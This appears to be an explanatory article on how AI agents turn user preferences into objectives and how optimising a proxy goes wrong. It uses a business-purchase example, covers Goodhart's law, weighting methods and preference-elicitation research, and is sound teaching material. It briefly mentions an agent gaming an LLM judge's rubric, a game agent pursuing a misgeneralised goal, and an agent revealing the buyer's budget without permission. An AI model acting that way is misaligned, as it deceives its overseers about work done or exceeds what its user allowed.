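# Turning a user's preferences into an objective for an AI agent, and the risk of optimising a proxy

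## What is an agent's objective, and when is it a proxy?

An AI agent is a software system that takes a goal from a person and works towards it without step-by-step instructions. It may search the web, compare products, write to other people and, in some recent systems, spend money. Most current agents run on a large language model (LLM), a system that has learned to read and write ordinary prose from very large amounts of text, so a person can describe what they want in their own words. The agent can usually do or recommend only a few of the possible options, so it must rank them. Its *objective* is the rule, formula or instruction it uses to rank them.

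In some tasks, the agent's objective is practically the same as what the user wants. If someone wants the lowest price for a particular model of television, new and delivered by Friday, the rule is unambiguous, and an offer that satisfies it will satisfy them. Most wishes are harder to specify or measure. Nobody can list everything that makes a house pleasant to live in, or observe on the day they buy an investment how it will perform over the next ten years. In such cases, the agent ranks options by something it can measure instead, called a *proxy*.

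How far a proxy falls short depends a good deal on the task. *The Coasean Singularity* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025), an economic analysis of markets with AI agents, compares the two sides of a house sale. The seller wants a high price and a quick sale, so the seller's agent needs to learn little more than how the seller trades money against time. The buyer's agent has to learn preferences about light, location, the age of the building and much else that the buyer may never have put into words. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to do worse where people care about far more things than they can easily express.

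### One request, five stages

Buying a small company is towards the difficult end of that range. Suppose a buyer asks an agent for "a stable local business under $1 million that I don't have to run myself". Five stages separate what the buyer wants from what the agent recommends, and each can add its own error.

The starting point is what the buyer wants, which might be a lasting income from a company near home while they keep their present job. The *true value* of a business is roughly how good the buyer would judge it to be if they knew what owning it was like. What they want now can differ from that. A first-time buyer may not know that an owner with a good manager still gets calls at night, or may overestimate how much they would mind the calls. This error, an uninformed preference, exists before the agent has done anything.

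The buyer then has to state what they want. Only one of the four conditions in the request contains a number, and even that one is ambiguous, since "under $1 million" could mean the asking price or the total cost including stock and the lease deposit. The buyer also says nothing about companies that depend on a single customer, because the possibility has not occurred to them. People cannot state their preferences completely or consistently, which Shahidi and colleagues call the "articulation limits" of the principal, the person an agent acts for.

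Next, the buyer, a software developer or the agent itself turns the buyer's sentence into an objective. A reasonable version would require an asking price below $1 million, a location within 30 miles of the buyer's home and a salaried manager already in place, and would prefer companies whose revenue has changed least over the past three years. Past revenue is then a proxy for future income, and a salaried manager is a proxy for the owner's free time. Errors at this step come from translating the sentence into measurable criteria. Some agents don't use a formula and instead have the language model judge each listing against the buyer's sentence. The proxy is then the model's interpretation of words like "stable", which is harder to inspect than a filter.

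Once the objective is fixed, the agent has to estimate each company's score from incomplete data. One listing gives revenue for a single year, so the agent guesses the other two. In another, the only evidence that the manager is willing to stay is the seller's word. Errors in these estimates can produce a bad ranking even if the objective is faultless.

Finally, the agent searches or acts, and it can make errors in either. In searching, it may miss the best company in the county because the owner never advertised it. In acting, it may do something the buyer would not have allowed, such as telling a seller's broker how much the buyer can afford.

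Suppose the agent's first choice is a commercial laundry eleven miles away, priced at $840,000, with a salaried manager and almost flat revenue. The revenue is flat because one hospital contract supplies most of it, and that contract ends in the spring. The manager is the owner's daughter, who plans to leave when the business is sold. The laundry meets every written criterion and the agent has read every figure correctly, yet the buyer would reject it on learning that the contract is ending or that the manager is leaving.

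This is *misspecification*, a difference between the objective the agent received and what the user wants. It includes both what the buyer didn't mention and what the translation distorted. Misreading a balance sheet is an estimation error, not misspecification. Misspecification can occur even when nobody is careless, as in this case, where the four written criteria were sensible.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, a survey of agents that adapt to individual users, put the same gap into symbols. The agent holds an internal representation of the user's preferences, written p̂, which it builds from the user's statements, corrections, ratings and past behaviour. For a task Q it follows a policy π, a rule for choosing actions, and the result is a whole course of events τ. A function R(τ) stands for the user's satisfaction with those events. In slightly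 simplified form, the best policy is

π* = arg max E[R(τ)], where τ results from acting on π( · | Q, p̂).

The best policy gives the highest expected satisfaction, but the agent can choose its actions only on the basis of p̂. The survey describes a feedback loop between the two, in which the user reacts to the outcome and the agent revises p̂. How well this works must depend on how often the user gives feedback. Someone who asks for film recommendations can correct the agent every evening, but the buyer of a business gives one verdict, perhaps two years after the sale, when it is too late to choose differently.

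### How hard the agent searches

A misspecified objective can be harmless if it ranks the options in the same order as their true value, because the agent still picks the best one even if the scores are inaccurate. It becomes a problem when the error changes which option ranks first. This depends partly on *optimisation pressure*, or how hard the agent searches for a high score. One simple measure of this pressure is the number of options the agent compares.

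A broker with a dozen businesses for sale exerts little pressure. The buyer sees most of them, and the one with the flattest revenue is probably fairly ordinary. An agent that searches ten thousand listings will find some with extraordinarily flat revenue, including companies like the laundry, whose figures look good for a reason the criteria do not capture. The agent returns those companies because they score highest. The wider search will also find good businesses the broker never had, so more pressure is not bad in itself. Whether the gain outweighs the loss depends on the statistics of the errors and on what the objective leaves out.

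### Two failures that look similar

A buyer who receives a bad recommendation does not know what caused it. The cause may be a misspecified objective, but two other causes are also common, and they require different fixes.

The agent may be too weak for the task. It might overlook a listing, confuse revenue with profit or invent a figure. When the agent misinterprets what the person said about their preferences, Shahidi and colleagues call this "synthesis limits". They argue that better models will shrink this part of the gap, while the part that comes from the user's own uncertainty or inability to explain may remain. A stronger agent with the buyer's four criteria as its objective will find the laundry sooner and with fewer mistakes.

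However, stronger models are also better at guessing what a person left out. In an example from Shahidi and colleagues, a worker on a research platform writes that they never accept tasks that involve recording audio, and a model can reasonably infer that they would dislike recording video too. A capable agent might likewise guess that a buyer who asks for stability doesn't want a company with only one customer. Capability therefore reduces misspecification when the missing preference is common, but it helps much less when the buyer is unusual or hasn't made up their mind.

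The other possibility is that the specification was right but the model learned something else in training, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent earned its reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past the coin to the end. The reward was correct, but running right had earned just as much of it in training as seeking the coin. An agent for business buyers could go wrong in the same way. If the right answer in all its training cases happened to be a company listed with a broker, it might learn to favour brokers' listings, even though nobody had specified that criterion.

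We can distinguish misspecification from the other two failures by scoring the available companies against the written objective, using correct data. If the recommended business scores highest and the buyer still has good reason to reject it, the objective is wrong. If another company scores higher, the agent either failed at the task or competently pursued a different goal. Telling those two apart usually takes several cases, because a wrongly learned goal tends to push every answer in the same direction, while a weak agent's mistakes are more scattered. The check works less well when the only objective is a sentence in English, because two readers may score the same company differently.

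### Early statements of the problem

Wiener (1960) described this worry in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* before any machine could have bought a business. Norbert Wiener was the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He started with checkers programs that gave numerical weights to features like the pieces' value and mobility, and chose the move with the highest total. A more advanced program also reviewed past games and adjusted the weights to fit the ones that had been won. Within a few hours of play, it could beat the person who had written it.

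The rules of checkers define winning, and Wiener asked what would happen in situations where the rules do not. He supposed that a military machine learned its strategy from a war game, since nobody could train it on real nuclear wars. If the game's rules for victory differed from what the country wanted, the machine might well find a policy that won on points but destroyed the nation. In his commercial example, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsalable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. He compared both cases to W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death.

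Wiener's conclusion applies to machines that act too fast, or too irrevocably, for anyone to step in, a condition people often leave out when they repeat it. He argued that users of such a machine had better be sure they have given it the purpose they really desire and not "merely a colorful imitation of it". Speed matters in this argument as much as the wrong purpose does, because the owner of a slower bottle factory with the same instructions would have had time to notice the problem.

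Economists met a related problem in monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks that wanted to control inflation could not set it directly, so they began to base policy on measures of the money supply. *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984) describes the United Kingdom's experience with the system it adopted in 1971 as troublesome. It is a reprint of a paper by the British economist Charles Goodhart for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. Goodhart claimed that a pattern found in past statistics is likely to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the original paper, identifies it as the first reference to "Goodhart's law".

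In *Goodhart's law* (2018), an account reposted by a central-banking blog, Goodhart explains what prompted the remark. Each country had picked the monetary measure with the steadiest past relationship to national income. By 1975 many such relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures governments had chosen as targets. (We would expect any measure picked for its good past fit to predict somewhat less well later, even if nobody reacted to the choice.) Goodhart recalls the line as a humorous throwaway based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. He thinks it holds so often because the people under control change their behaviour to meet the target, and because the authorities, who want to report success, may overlook the manipulation.

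Goodhart's law has spread well beyond central banking, mostly in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, warn that people use the name so widely that its meaning may have become ambiguous. They distinguish several failures that it covers. In each, a metric helps to improve a system up to a point, after which further optimisation is useless or harmful.

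Also in 1975, the management scholar Steven Kerr published *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*, which drew its examples from organisations. Universities hope for good teaching but promote professors for their research. Orphanages exist to place children in good homes, but where the budget depends on the number of children in residence, directors have a reason to make adoption difficult. Kerr argued that the people in these institutions behave sensibly, given what they are rewarded for.

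In Wiener's bottle factory, the machine faithfully follows a wrong instruction, and nobody games it. In Goodhart's and Kerr's cases, the measure fails because people respond to it. The buyer's agent could fail in both ways. It will apply the flat-revenue test literally, and once sellers learn that agents favour flat revenue and a manager already in place, some will arrange their accounts and job titles to match.

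### Why the question is practical in late 2026

Consumer agents now do this kind of work for ordinary subscribers. OpenAI launched Dots, personal agents within ChatGPT, for Pro subscribers in September 2026 and extended them to Plus subscribers on December 2 (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, presented the move as part of a contest with Meta's rival assistant. A Dot can sign in to websites for its user and take on standing tasks. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of watching for apartments that match the user's budget and preferences, which is a smaller version of the business buyer's request. According to the same announcement, Dots will also find ways to help before the user asks, so they will have some objectives that the user never stated.

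Dots can also make purchases. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a payment system that hides the user's card details from the agent and requires a security check for every purchase. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that users review the items and the total, choose a card and approve the payment with a face or fingerprint scan. It adds that OpenAI intends to give the agents more control over time.

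For now, users have the chance to intervene that Wiener thought essential, at least when a payment is involved. But they give approval only after the agent has interpreted the request, estimated the scores and discarded most of the options. They can refuse a plainly wrong purchase, but they won't see an apartment that the agent rejected because the rent was $20 over a limit they would gladly have stretched.

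## How are stated criteria written as a formula?

The agent in the example ranked companies by how little their revenue had changed, and it found the laundry. Suppose the buyer also cares about earnings and how many hours a week the company would take. Three companies pass the price cap. Company A earns $180,000 a year, takes ten hours of the owner's time a week, and has revenue that varies by about 10% from year to year. Company B earns $320,000, takes 45 hours, and has revenue that varies by 25%. Company C earns $240,000, takes 25 hours, and has revenue that varies by 15%. No company is best on every criterion, so the agent's choice depends on how its objective trades one criterion against another. Most objectives take one of six forms or combine a few of them.

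| Form | What the buyer's version might look like |
|---|---|
| Hard constraints | Under $1 million, and no more than 30 hours a week |
| Strict priority order | Fewest hours first, with earnings only to break ties |
| Additive score | Half the weight on earnings, a quarter each on hours and steady revenue |
| Expected utility | The chance of each possible income, and how much the buyer would value it |
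| Rubric with an LLM judge | "Up to five points if the company could run for a month without its owner" |
| Instruction in a prompt | "Find me something stable that I don't have to run myself" |

### Constraints and priority orders

A *hard constraint* is a condition an option must meet, whatever its other merits. It suits a real limit, such as the most a bank will lend. It can be wrong for a limit on hours, because somebody who says "no more than 30 hours" may only mean that they would want a good reason to work more. A cap of 30 rules out a company that needs 31 hours even if it earns twice as much, and it treats a company that needs 29 hours the same as one that needs five. Several constraints together can also rule out every option. If the buyer asks for at least $250,000 and at most 20 hours, A, B and C all fail.

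A *strict priority order*, which decision theorists call lexicographic, works like alphabetical order. The agent compares options on the first criterion and looks at the second only to break a tie. A wins if hours come first, and B wins if earnings come first. C cannot win under any order because it isn't the best on any single criterion, though many buyers would like it most. Two companies almost never earn exactly the same amount, so a buyer who puts earnings first is in practice telling the agent to ignore everything else.

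One obvious repair is to treat small differences as ties, but this can make the preferences circular. Suppose earnings come first, but the agent ignores any difference under $100,000 and goes by hours instead. A then beats C, because their earnings are only $60,000 apart and A takes less time. C beats B for the same reason. But B beats A, because it earns $140,000 more. The agent's recommendation will then depend on the order in which it compares the companies. Sorting earnings into fixed bands avoids the circle, but a tiny difference in earnings can then decide the choice if it crosses the edge of a band.

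### The additive score

The usual way to allow trade-offs is to score each criterion separately and add up the results:

U(x) = Σ wᵢvᵢ(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the option's level on criterion i. The function vᵢ converts that level to a common scale, with 0 for the worst level and 1 for the best. The *weight* wᵢ is the number that says how much the criterion counts, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose the buyer gives earnings a weight of 0.5 and gives hours and revenue variation 0.25 each, and the agent draws each vᵢ as a straight line from the worst company on the list to the best. C's earnings are 43% of the way from worst to best, its hours 57% and its variation 67%, so

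U(C) = 0.5 × 0.429 + 0.25 × 0.571 + 0.25 × 0.667 = 0.524.

A and B both score 0.500, so C wins by doing fairly well on every criterion. But a small change in the weights can change the winner. If the two smaller weights stay equal to each other, C leads only while the weight on earnings is between about 0.47 and 0.52. A wins below that range, and B wins above it. Few people could say whether their weight on earnings should be 0.46, which picks A, or 0.50, which picks C.

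Adding up scores like this is legitimate only if the buyer's preferences satisfy *mutual preferential independence*. This means that, for every group of criteria, the buyer's preferences among combinations within the group stay the same whatever levels the other criteria are fixed at. With three or more criteria, an additive score can rank options as the buyer would if and only if this condition holds. The classic treatment is Keeney and Raiffa (2014), *Tradeoffs Under Certainty*, a chapter of a textbook first published in 1976. Smith and Dyer (2021) restate the condition in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*.

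A buyer with a large loan can break the condition. Suppose they owe the bank $150,000 a year. If the company earns $180,000, one bad year could mean a missed payment, so they would work many extra hours in exchange for steadier revenue. If it earns $320,000, they would work very few. The number of extra hours they would accept for steadier revenue depends on earnings, and no choice of weights can represent that. The agent may do better with a different criterion, such as the income left after the loan payment in a bad year.

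The theorem guarantees that suitable functions vᵢ exist, but someone still has to find them. Analysts usually take one criterion at a time and ask the person to rate its levels from 0 to 100, or to name the level that gives half of the improvement from worst to best. Smith and Dyer point out that this requires *difference independence* as well as preferential independence. Difference independence means that an improvement on one criterion is worth the same whatever the levels of the others.

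In Smith and Dyer's counterexample, a person values a life as q × √l × u(c), where q is quality of health between 0.2 and 1, l is the number of years and c is yearly consumption. Preferential independence holds here, and taking logarithms turns the product into a valid additive score. But better health is worth more to this person in a longer life. If an analyst asks for the halfway point between 0.2 and 1, the natural answer is 0.6, whereas the valid additive score puts it at 0.447. A formula that adds up scores based on the natural answers can rank lives wrongly. With equal weights on health and length, for instance, it ranks 50 years at quality 0.2 above 12.5 years at 0.5, but the person prefers the second. Having an LLM rate a company's earnings out of ten, then its hours, then its revenue, relies on the same assumption, that an improvement on one criterion is worth the same whatever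 the levels of the others.

### Why a weight means nothing without a range

A fourth company, D, earns $700,000, needs 60 hours a week and has revenue that varies by 40%. It costs more than $1 million, so the buyer cannot have it. But if the software sets its scales before applying the price filter, D still widens all three scales.

| Company | Earnings | Hours a week | Variation | Score, scaled over A–C | Score, scaled over A–D |
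|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $180,000 | 10 | 10% | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| B | $320,000 | 45 | 25% | 0.500 | 0.335 |
| C | $240,000 | 25 | 15% | 0.524 | 0.441 |
| D (over the cap) | $700,000 | 60 | 40% | – | 0.500 |

Once the filter removes D, A leads C by 0.500 to 0.441, although neither company has changed and the buyer's preferences are the same. The change is in what Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, calls a value trade-off, meaning how much of one objective makes up for a loss on another. The weights imply that saving one hour a week is worth $2,000 of annual earnings on the first set of scales, but $5,200 on the second. To keep the $2,000 rate after D is added, the agent would have to change the weights to about 0.68, 0.13 and 0.18, and C would then lead A again.

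"Earnings matter twice as much as hours" is an incomplete instruction because the user hasn't specified which difference in earnings they are comparing with which difference in hours. British government guidance from 2024, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, warns analysts never to derive weights from importance alone. In its example, safety is very important to a family choosing a car, but it should have little weight if all the cars on their list are about equally safe.

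The guidance recommends *swing weighting* instead. Participants first decide which criterion has the most significant swing from the worst option to the best and give it 100, then rate the other swings against it. Our buyer would have to say whether going from $180,000 to $320,000 matters more than going from 45 hours to ten, and by how much. The guidance also says analysts should remove options that miss a minimum standard before this process begins, which would have excluded D from the scales.

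People find the adjustment hard to make. In two experiments reported in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995), participants who stated importance directly gave weights that did not respond to the range at all. Swing weights and explicit trade-offs did respond, but by less than the theory requires. Monat's (2009) review, *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, found the same thing across the literature. Two of the studies it lists averaged 0.34 on an index where 0 is no adjustment and 1 is a full adjustment. In Monat's example, a car buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 when choosing between three cars that cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. If the weight is not adjusted for that tiny range, the cheapest car wins easily, although it is the worst of the three on fuel economy, performance and style.

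Monat suggests fixing the ends of each scale from the person's experience or aspirations before looking at the list. If the buyer's earnings scale always runs from $100,000 to $500,000, adding a listing can't change how A compares with C. He argues that people can then safely use plain importance weights. This part is less convincing, since the weights still depend on where the ends are, and a buyer may not have had those ends in mind when choosing a weight. An agent could make a simpler check by telling the buyer that, under its current weights, an hour a week is worth $5,200 a year, which the buyer can reject.

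### Uncertain outcomes

So far the agent has treated every figure as known. The criterion for revenue variation is a crude allowance for risk, because it takes off the same amount for a 25% swing whether the company earns $180,000 or $320,000. The standard alternative is *expected utility*. The agent lists the possible outcomes s, estimates a probability pₛ for each, and picks the option with the highest

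EU = Σ pₛu(xₛ),

where u is a *utility function*, which gives preferred outcomes higher numbers. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that anyone whose choices between gambles satisfy four axioms behaves as if they maximised a sum of this kind.

The shape of u determines risk aversion. If each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, the curve flattens as income rises, and a loss lowers utility more than an equal gain raises it. Suppose a buyer whose utility is the logarithm of annual income is choosing between a company that will earn $240,000 for certain and one that is equally likely to earn $120,000 or $400,000. The second has a higher average, $260,000, but the buyer values it the same as a certain income of about $219,000 and so prefers the first.

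Expected utility also handles the loan in the earlier example, since u can fall steeply below $150,000. But the agent now needs probabilities that nobody knows, and the buyer has to answer questions about gambles. Adding up separate criteria also becomes harder to justify. *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets* (Fishburn, 1965) states the condition for doing so, which is that the person must be indifferent between certain pairs of gambles. Suppose one gamble gives an even chance of $320,000 with ten hours or $180,000 with 45 hours, and another gives an even chance of $320,000 with 45 hours or $180,000 with ten. Both gambles have the same odds on earnings and the same odds on hours, so an additive utility must rate them equally, but a buyer who dreads long hours for little money will prefer the second.

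### Rubrics and prompts

Much of what a buyer cares about isn't in any database, such as whether a manager would stay after the sale, but a language model can assess it from the listing and the emails. One way to use that ability is to write a *rubric*, a list of criteria with points for each, and have a model, called an *LLM judge*, grade the options against it. If the agent adds up the points, the result is again an additive score, with the judge supplying each vᵢ. The conditions on independence and range still apply, though the verbal labels make them easy to forget. The judge also introduces errors, since the order and presentation of the options can affect its marks. An agent that works towards a rubric may learn to get high marks from the judge without doing the job.

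The other way is to leave the objective as an instruction in a prompt. This keeps everything the buyer said, including hedges, and lets the model fill gaps with common sense. But nobody can look up what an hour is worth, and a small change of wording may alter that value. Users of trading agents face a similar choice between setting sliders and describing a strategy in prose.

### How well a formula fits a person

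A linear formula drastically simplifies a person's preferences, and *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) tested how often one predicts what people choose. The researchers asked 26 people, recruited through academic communities, to compare hypothetical results of the US system for allocating donor hearts. Each result had six measures, including the years of life gained per donor, the survival rate on the waiting list and the average distance a heart travelled. Each participant answered about 40 questions, which an algorithm chose based on their earlier answers. The researchers fitted a separate set of weights for each person, then tested the weights on ten new random comparisons.

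The fitted formula matched 75.8% of these validation answers exactly. Some of the misses were cases where the person had answered "too close to call", which the formula could match only with an exact tie. Excluding all "too close to call" answers raises the figure to 80.0%. Zilberstein and colleagues also report a figure of 93.6%, which excludes the same answers and counts the formula as correct if it scored the wrong option higher by no more than 0.1. The formula is therefore wrong about one in five clear choices, mostly where it gives the options similar scores. That may be tolerable for a shortlist of companies, but it is less so for picking a single winner among near-equals, which is where a long search tends to end up.

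Thirteen of the participants had also explained their choices in writing, so the researchers could check whether an LLM with these explanations would do better than the formula without them. The best LLM method, which also had each person's fitted weights, reached 79.2% on these people's answers, against 82.3% for the formula. The gap is about four of the 130 answers, and two of the three models were small, so the result doesn't show that formulas beat language models. But it does show that people's own explanations added less than one might expect.

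There is also a theoretical reason to accept the simplification. If the researchers assumed only that people want more of each good thing, the information needed to find the best outcome for even two people could grow exponentially with the number of criteria, requiring more questions than anyone would answer. However, the validation test could not reveal a missing criterion, because the new comparisons used the same six figures as the old ones. In the buyer's case, a formula could pass such a test perfectly and still recommend the laundry.

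### Language models as translators

Few buyers will answer 40 questions, and fewer will write down weights, so an agent can instead ask a language model to turn the buyer's description into an objective. *LISTEN to Your Preferences* (Jovine, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways of doing this on flights, headphones and university exam timetables. For each task, an expert described what they wanted in ordinary English and separately ranked some of the options by hand.

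The first algorithm, LISTEN-U, has the model write weights for an additive score:

1. The model reads the description and the definitions of the criteria, and proposes a weight for each numerical one.
2. Ordinary code rescales every criterion to run from 0 to 1 over the whole candidate set, scores all the options and finds the winner.
3. The model sees the winner in its original units, along with details like the brand, criticises it and revises the weights.
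4. The last two steps repeat until the budget of model calls runs out.

The model generates the first set of weights before it is given any options, so the range problem affects them fully. The third step gives the model a chance to detect errors.

The second algorithm, LISTEN-T, uses no formula. It draws random batches of options, asks the model to pick the best option from each, and then asks it to choose among those picks. It can therefore account for preferences that weights can't express, but it never considers options outside those batches.

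Whether LISTEN-U or LISTEN-T works better depends on whether a linear score can express the preference. To measure this, Jovine and colleagues generated 1,000 random sets of weights and counted how often the top-scoring option was also the expert's favourite. They call this share *concordance*. For headphones it was 0.232, and LISTEN-U did very well. When they added a strict budget and some compulsory features to the description, concordance fell to 0.053 and LISTEN-U got much worse, while LISTEN-T held steady. We would expect this, because a weighted sum lets a good battery make up for a price over the limit. An agent that applied the strict conditions first and scored only the remaining options would avoid much of this problem.

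Concordance is an imperfect guide, though. It was lowest for exam timetables, at 0.001, yet LISTEN-U started near random selection on that task and improved to give the best result of any method. The low figure may be partly because the set held almost 5,000 timetables, so random weights would rarely select any particular favourite. LISTEN-U failed on one of the flight tasks, whereas LISTEN-T beat random choice and an equal-weights score on every task. All of these results depend on a single expert's ranking for each task.

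Both algorithms assume that the model's judgments of what the user wants are reasonably stable. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tests that assumption. The researchers gave a model a short description of a user's preferences and asked it for judgments in dollars. If the judgments come from one utility function, each item x is worth some amount U(x), and an offer of that item at price p is worth U(x) − p. The researchers then checked whether any set of item values could reproduce the model's average answers.

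They used two kinds of question. One asks for the most the user would pay for an item. The other shows two offers and asks how much the price of the second would have to change for the user to be indifferent between them. This allows two consistency tests:

- *The path test.* The model compares offer A with offer B directly. It also compares A with some intermediate offer M, and M with B. The two steps should add up to the direct answer.
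- *The item test.* Suppose the model thinks the user would pay up to $2,500 a month for one flat, listed at $2,200, and up to $3,000 for another, listed at $2,900. The first is a bargain by $300 and the second by $100. Asked to compare the offers, the model should answer that the second rent has to fall by $200.

Ford and colleagues asked each of six models 300 questions about flights, apartments and hotels, asking each question 15 times to separate lasting disagreement from random variation. The table gives the share of comparisons that failed each test at the 95% level. A reversal means the two kinds of question clearly favour opposite offers. The last column gives the typical error, as a share of the price, that remains in the hotel questions after fitting the best possible set of values.

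| Model | Failed path test | Failed item test | Reversals in item test | Remaining error, hotels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.8% | 85.4% | 12.5% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 53.1% | 77.1% | 8.3% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.5% | 83.3% | 2.1% | 19.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 39.6% | 64.6% | 4.2% | 23.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55.2% | 87.5% | 10.4% | 36.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 6.2% | 41.7% | 2.1% | 44.9% |

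For flights and apartments, the remaining error was much smaller, between 1.6% and 6.1% of the price. The hotel questions were also the least realistic, since they paired every star rating with every price, including a half-star room at $1,000 a night. Qwen's hotel error is the largest of all, and noisy answers make a real inconsistency harder to detect, so its low failure rates are probably not a sign of coherence.

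An agent that only needs a shortlist of flights could tolerate errors of this size, and most of the failures did not change which offer ranked higher. The reversals are more serious because, in up to one comparison in eight, the user would get a different recommendation depending on which question the agent's developer chose to ask, and nothing in the user's description would explain the difference. At a minimum, an agent should use the same kind of question for all the options it ranks.

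The test also assumes that a dollar matters equally at every price. Smith and Dyer warn about the same assumption in a different setting, where a doctor on a higher salary might pay more to live in San Francisco. Someone with a fixed budget could fail the item test for good reasons, and so could a model that imitates them faithfully. A fixed budget seems a more plausible reason for failing with rents of $3,400 a month than with flights of a few hundred dollars.

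Neither test measures whether a model is right about the person, so a model could pass both with values that the user would reject outright. The study had no human participants, so where two answers conflict, nobody can tell which is closer to what the user would say. People's statements of what they would pay also shift with the framing of the question, and Ford and colleagues suggest putting the same questions to humans to find out whether the models are any less consistent than the people they stand in for.

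## How can an agent learn preferences by asking?

When a language model's guesses about a user contradict each other, the agent can ask the user instead. Few people will answer hundreds of questions, and some of their answers will be careless, so the agent has to choose its questions well and decide how far to trust each answer. The standard method estimates the user's weights with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities given new evidence.

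### One question and one update

In the business buyer's example, company A takes the least time, B earns the most, and C is in between on every criterion. Suppose the agent considers only three possible weights on earnings, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and splits the remaining weight equally between hours and revenue variation. Before asking anything, it gives each of the three a probability of one third, which is its *prior*. Company A ranks first if the weight on earnings is 0.3, C if it is 0.5, and B if it is 0.7.

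The agent now asks whether the buyer would rather have A or B. To learn from the answer, it needs a *likelihood*, which is the probability of that answer under each possible set of weights. A common choice is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A ≻ B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[U(A) − U(B)] / T))

This is the probability that the buyer picks A. It is 50% if the two companies have equal scores and approaches 100% as A's lead grows. The temperature T sets how noisy the buyer's answers are. At a low temperature, the buyer nearly always picks the company with the higher score, while at a high temperature their answers are close to random.

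Suppose T is 0.2 and the buyer picks A. The agent multiplies each prior probability by the likelihood of that answer, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

| Weight on earnings | U(A) | U(B) | Prior | Chance of picking A | Probability after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.333 | 0.881 | 0.587 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.333 |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.333 | 0.119 | 0.079 |

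The agent recommends the company with the highest expected score. That was C before the question, but it is now A, by 0.60 to 0.54. The agent still gives B an 8% chance of being the best, because the buyer may have answered carelessly.

The agent could have asked about A and C instead. To compare questions, it measures its uncertainty by the entropy H = −Σ p log₂ p, which is zero when it is sure and highest when all the possibilities are equally likely. The *expected information gain* of a question q is the average fall in entropy over its possible answers o:

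EIG(q) = H(now) − Σ P(o) H(after o)

The entropy starts at 1.585 bits. Asking about A and B reduces it to 1.270 bits whichever company the buyer picks, a gain of 0.315 bits. Asking about A and C would gain only 0.073 bits on average, because A and C have fairly similar scores under all three sets of weights, so the buyer could plausibly pick either company under any of them. The agent asks the question with the highest gain, updates its probabilities and repeats.

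An older approach treats each answer as a strict constraint and discards every set of weights that contradicts it. This is fast, but one careless answer can permanently eliminate the user's true weights. The Bayesian method avoids that, but needs a prior and much more computation. Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues (2024) propose a compromise in *Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models*. Their program counts how many of the user's answers each set of weights contradicts, keeps the sets with the fewest contradictions or nearly the fewest, and stops when the same option is best under all of them. They assume the user is equally likely to make a mistake on every question. Bradley-Terry seems more realistic because it makes mistakes more likely when the options are close.

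### GUIDE: an interview about investments

Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues (2026), in *GUIDE*, apply the Bayesian method to choosing an investment portfolio. Their system keeps 200 *particles*, each of which is a complete set of weights with a probability attached. Utility is an additive score over dimensions such as risk or fees, and each dimension combines several measured features of a portfolio. (Confusingly, a high weight on the dimension called "risk tolerance" favours safer portfolios.)

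The user starts by describing what they want. A language model, Claude Opus 4.7, rates how strongly the message bears on each dimension and in which direction, and the software uses these ratings to adjust the particles' probabilities by a limited amount. A statement such as "I love volatility" therefore counts as the same kind of evidence as a choice between two portfolios.

For at least the first two turns, GUIDE only tries to discover which dimensions matter to the user. It then calibrates their weights, and can ask the user to choose between two portfolios, say which of two dimensions matters more, or confirm a rule. GUIDE calculates the expected information gain of each candidate question, with some corrections, and the language model words only the highest-scoring one. The gain is about the ranking of the portfolios, so GUIDE doesn't ask about differences in weights that wouldn't change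 the order.

Rules cover preferences that weights express badly, such as "nothing above 40% risk". A hard rule excludes portfolios that break it, while a soft rule only makes the particles that conflict with it less probable. If a high-scoring portfolio breaks a rule, GUIDE can ask whether the rule is absolute and where the limit lies. For example, it could ask a business buyer who wanted no more than 30 hours a week whether 31 is acceptable. GUIDE also demotes a hard rule if the user's choices keep breaking it.

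The priors come from the investor survey of the National Financial Capability Study, a US survey of people's finances. The software looks for groups whose answers differ clearly from the average. If investors over 55 tend to have shorter time horizons, for example, GUIDE assumes the same about a new user over 55 until their answers suggest otherwise. A developer can read, edit or delete each of these generalisations before GUIDE uses it.

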